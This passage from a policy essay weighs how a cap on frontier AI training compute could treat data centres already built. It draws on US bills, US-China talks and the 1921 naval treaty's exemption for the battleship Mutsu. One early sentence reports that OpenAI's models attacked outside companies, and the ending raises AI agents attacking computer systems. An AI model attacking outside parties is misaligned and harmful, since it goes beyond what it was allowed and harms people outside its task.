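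The companies' behaviour since the letter doesn't make clear how far they would go. OpenAI paused some training after its models attacked outside companies in July, but largely resumed it after strengthening its safeguards. In September, Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could make safety decisions confidently. The company was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Investors who buy in at that valuation will expect growth, which may make it harder for OpenAI to support a tight ceiling later.

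### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to test advanced models, with power to block dangerous ones. A fourth bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes much further. The table shows how each would probably affect a data center that is already running.

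| Bill | Main powers | Likely effect on an existing site |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Tests models and can block dangerous ones; sets no binding safety standards | Little, unless the regulator blocks a model |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model | The owner could train a model and then be unable to sell it |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies; can require limits on how fast capabilities grow | New models might have to improve more slowly, however large the site |
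| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bans superintelligence and systems with listed precursor traits; pauses advanced development | Frontier training would stop, and some existing models might become illegal to run |

The first three proposals regulate models and their developers, so there is no obvious need to exempt data centres, whose owners could keep every chip running on permitted work. The Sanders-Casar ban would reduce a site's revenue much more if the ban's list of traits covers models that companies already sell. The magazine *Reason* argued in November that it does.

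The SAFE AI Act's power to limit capability growth comes closest to a ceiling. The regulator could limit how much better new models may be without setting a FLOP limit, so companies couldn't raise the ceiling by building larger sites, though they could still argue over how to measure capability. The sponsors haven't emphasised this power. Their November announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, describes emergency authority to stop dangerous models but mentions neither data centers nor limits on capability growth.

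Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If that happened in March 2027, which would be very fast, they would begin in September 2028. On Epoch AI's projections, Hyperion's first 1.6 gigawatts and the Fairwater campus in Wisconsin would be finished by then, and five large Stargate sites would be due within about the next three months. An ordinary delay for writing rules would therefore give companies time to finish most of the clusters they are now building. Any of these bills would also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

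### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

Public statements from the United States and China cover AI incidents and dangerous capabilities, and the reported topics don't include compute limits. On September 8, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was due to lead the American delegation in AI talks that month, ruled out a pause. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) quotes him as saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His objection is to stopping alone, which leaves some room for a joint agreement.

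The agenda Bessent described in August reportedly included guardrails to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Reuters reported that the United States also wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and had suggested asking companies in both countries to police themselves. None of these measures would stop a company from using a larger cluster.

China's state broadcaster set out two conditions for talks in a post that observers widely read as a signal from the government. Negotiators would have to separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and the United States would have to show that any rules also applied to its own companies. The post raised the possibility of joint testing and regulation of capabilities that could cause serious harm. China's president, Xi Jinping, has also called for AI to remain under human control.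 China could still treat a compute ceiling as a matter of competition rather than security. In mid-November the Trump administration added rules against remote access to advanced American chips, which partly limited Chinese developers' ability to rent larger clusters abroad.

Xi visited the United States in September. Amodei has since welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The Center for American Progress had proposed something similar before the talks, along with a working group on pacing and a shared definition of the threats that would justify pacing, but it did not propose a limit on compute.

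If negotiators did turn to compute, American spending would largely decide which ceiling spared everyone, because the largest Chinese sites are so much smaller.

### How one battleship raised a limit

Negotiators have previously raised an arms limit to spare something a country had already paid for. The United States, Britain and Japan were spending heavily on battleships when the Washington Naval Conference opened on November 12, 1921. US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed that the three countries scrap a total of 66 large warships, including some still under construction, and stop building new ones for ten years. His plan would eventually limit the American and British battle fleets to 500,000 tons each and the Japanese fleet to 300,000.

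Hughes's list included the *Mutsu*, a new Japanese battleship with 16-inch guns, which the Americans considered unfinished. Japan replied that its navy had commissioned the ship in October, less than three weeks before the conference. Japanese schoolchildren had also given money towards building it, which made it especially awkward for the government to scrap.

Japan kept the *Mutsu* and gave up an older battleship, the *Settsu*. That would have left Japan with two battleships with 16-inch guns, against one for the United States and none for Britain. The Americans therefore finished two more, the *Colorado* and the *West Virginia*, and disposed of two old ships. Britain was allowed to build two new ones, the *Nelson* and the *Rodney*, and gave up four old ones. The tonnage limits rose by 5%, to 525,000 for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan. Sparing the *Mutsu* led to four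 more new battleships, although the total number didn't grow.

Most of the other unfinished ships did not survive as battleships. The United States had 15 large warships under construction when the conference opened. It finished two, converted two into aircraft carriers and scrapped or sank the other eleven, including the *Washington*, which was about three quarters complete. Heavy spending was therefore not enough to save a ship. In the *Mutsu*'s case, Japan could plausibly call the ship finished, its public cared about it, and the other countries needed Japan to sign.

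The treaty's rule for smaller warships looks even more like a headroom cap. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, slightly above Britain's largest recent cruisers, which Britain wanted to keep, but it didn't limit the number of cruisers. Navies then built many at the maximum size, and the three countries didn't agree on limits for total cruiser tonnage until 1930. A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP might similarly encourage companies to train one model after another at exactly that limit.

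Data centers differ from battleships in more than ownership. A government that scrapped a battleship saved the cost of running it, whereas a cluster is supposed to make money, so a tight AI ceiling is harder to agree on. But the treaty limited battleships themselves, which had few other uses. An AI ceiling limits training runs, so governments can forbid a run and let the cluster do other work. They don't need to raise the ceiling just because a site exists.

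An exemption for AI could also do more damage than the one for the *Mutsu* did. That exemption gave Japan one ship, but a company allowed one oversized training run can make and run as many copies of the resulting model as it has chips for. If someone steals or publishes the model's weights, closing the site can't undo the exemption.

### Ways to make a lower ceiling acceptable

Exempting existing sites would satisfy their owners immediately, but if the exemption covered every chip at an address, companies would keep adding chips there. An exemption tied to the serial numbers of chips already installed would shrink as those chips wore out, perhaps over five years. Even under this exemption, Colossus 2's present chips could in 100 days complete a training run five times the highest published ceiling.

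Exempting a fixed number of registered runs would be closer to the *Mutsu* bargain and easier to contain. A company could apply to finish one specified run above the ceiling, with the run's size recorded in advance. Other countries would probably want an exemption in return, so negotiators should assume that more will follow the first.

Governments could also remove the reward for a late rush of orders by counting only chips paid for and contracts signed before the talks were announced. But an exemption can prolong what it was meant to phase out. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 set strict standards for new power plants but exempted most existing ones, which is partly why owners kept some old coal plants running longer.

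Phasing in a ceiling would give companies time to use the hardware they had bought. For example, the ceiling could start at 10^28 FLOP, roughly twice what any single site can now do in 100 days, and fall by 37% a year. It would then reach 10^27 FLOP after five years, which is about the life of the chips. This schedule would slow progress but not stop it if algorithms kept getting three times more efficient each year, because the strongest permitted model would still improve as if its training compute were growing by about 90% a year.

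Governments would also have to keep to the schedule, and the Montreal Protocol shows they can. The 1987 treaty began with partial cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals, and governments deepened the cuts within a few years. By then, manufacturers were developing substitutes they could sell. For AI developers, the nearest substitutes for a larger training run are inference and smaller models, so a phase-in would be more credible if those businesses were already profitable.

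Governments could set a strict ceiling immediately if they compensated cluster owners. Owners who could still use their chips would have a weak legal claim, so paying them would mostly be a political choice. It could be unpopular, since 73% of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. Governments would also have to exclude spending after the talks began, or companies could build clusters expecting to be paid to stop.

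Allowing inference probably reduces political opposition the most relative to how much a government concedes, because the site can keep operating without any training runs above the ceiling. The most plausible package would combine it with an early cut-off date and perhaps a few registered runs. A company whose share price depends on larger models would still object.

The naval treaty also shows the risk of permitting another use. Its negotiators allowed countries to convert some unfinished warships into aircraft carriers, which seemed less important than battleships at the time. Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, and both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Inference could likewise become the more dangerous use of a cluster if companies run large numbers of AI agents to do research or attack computer systems. An agreement that exempts inference would need a way to add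 limits later, before owners and lenders come to depend on unlimited use.
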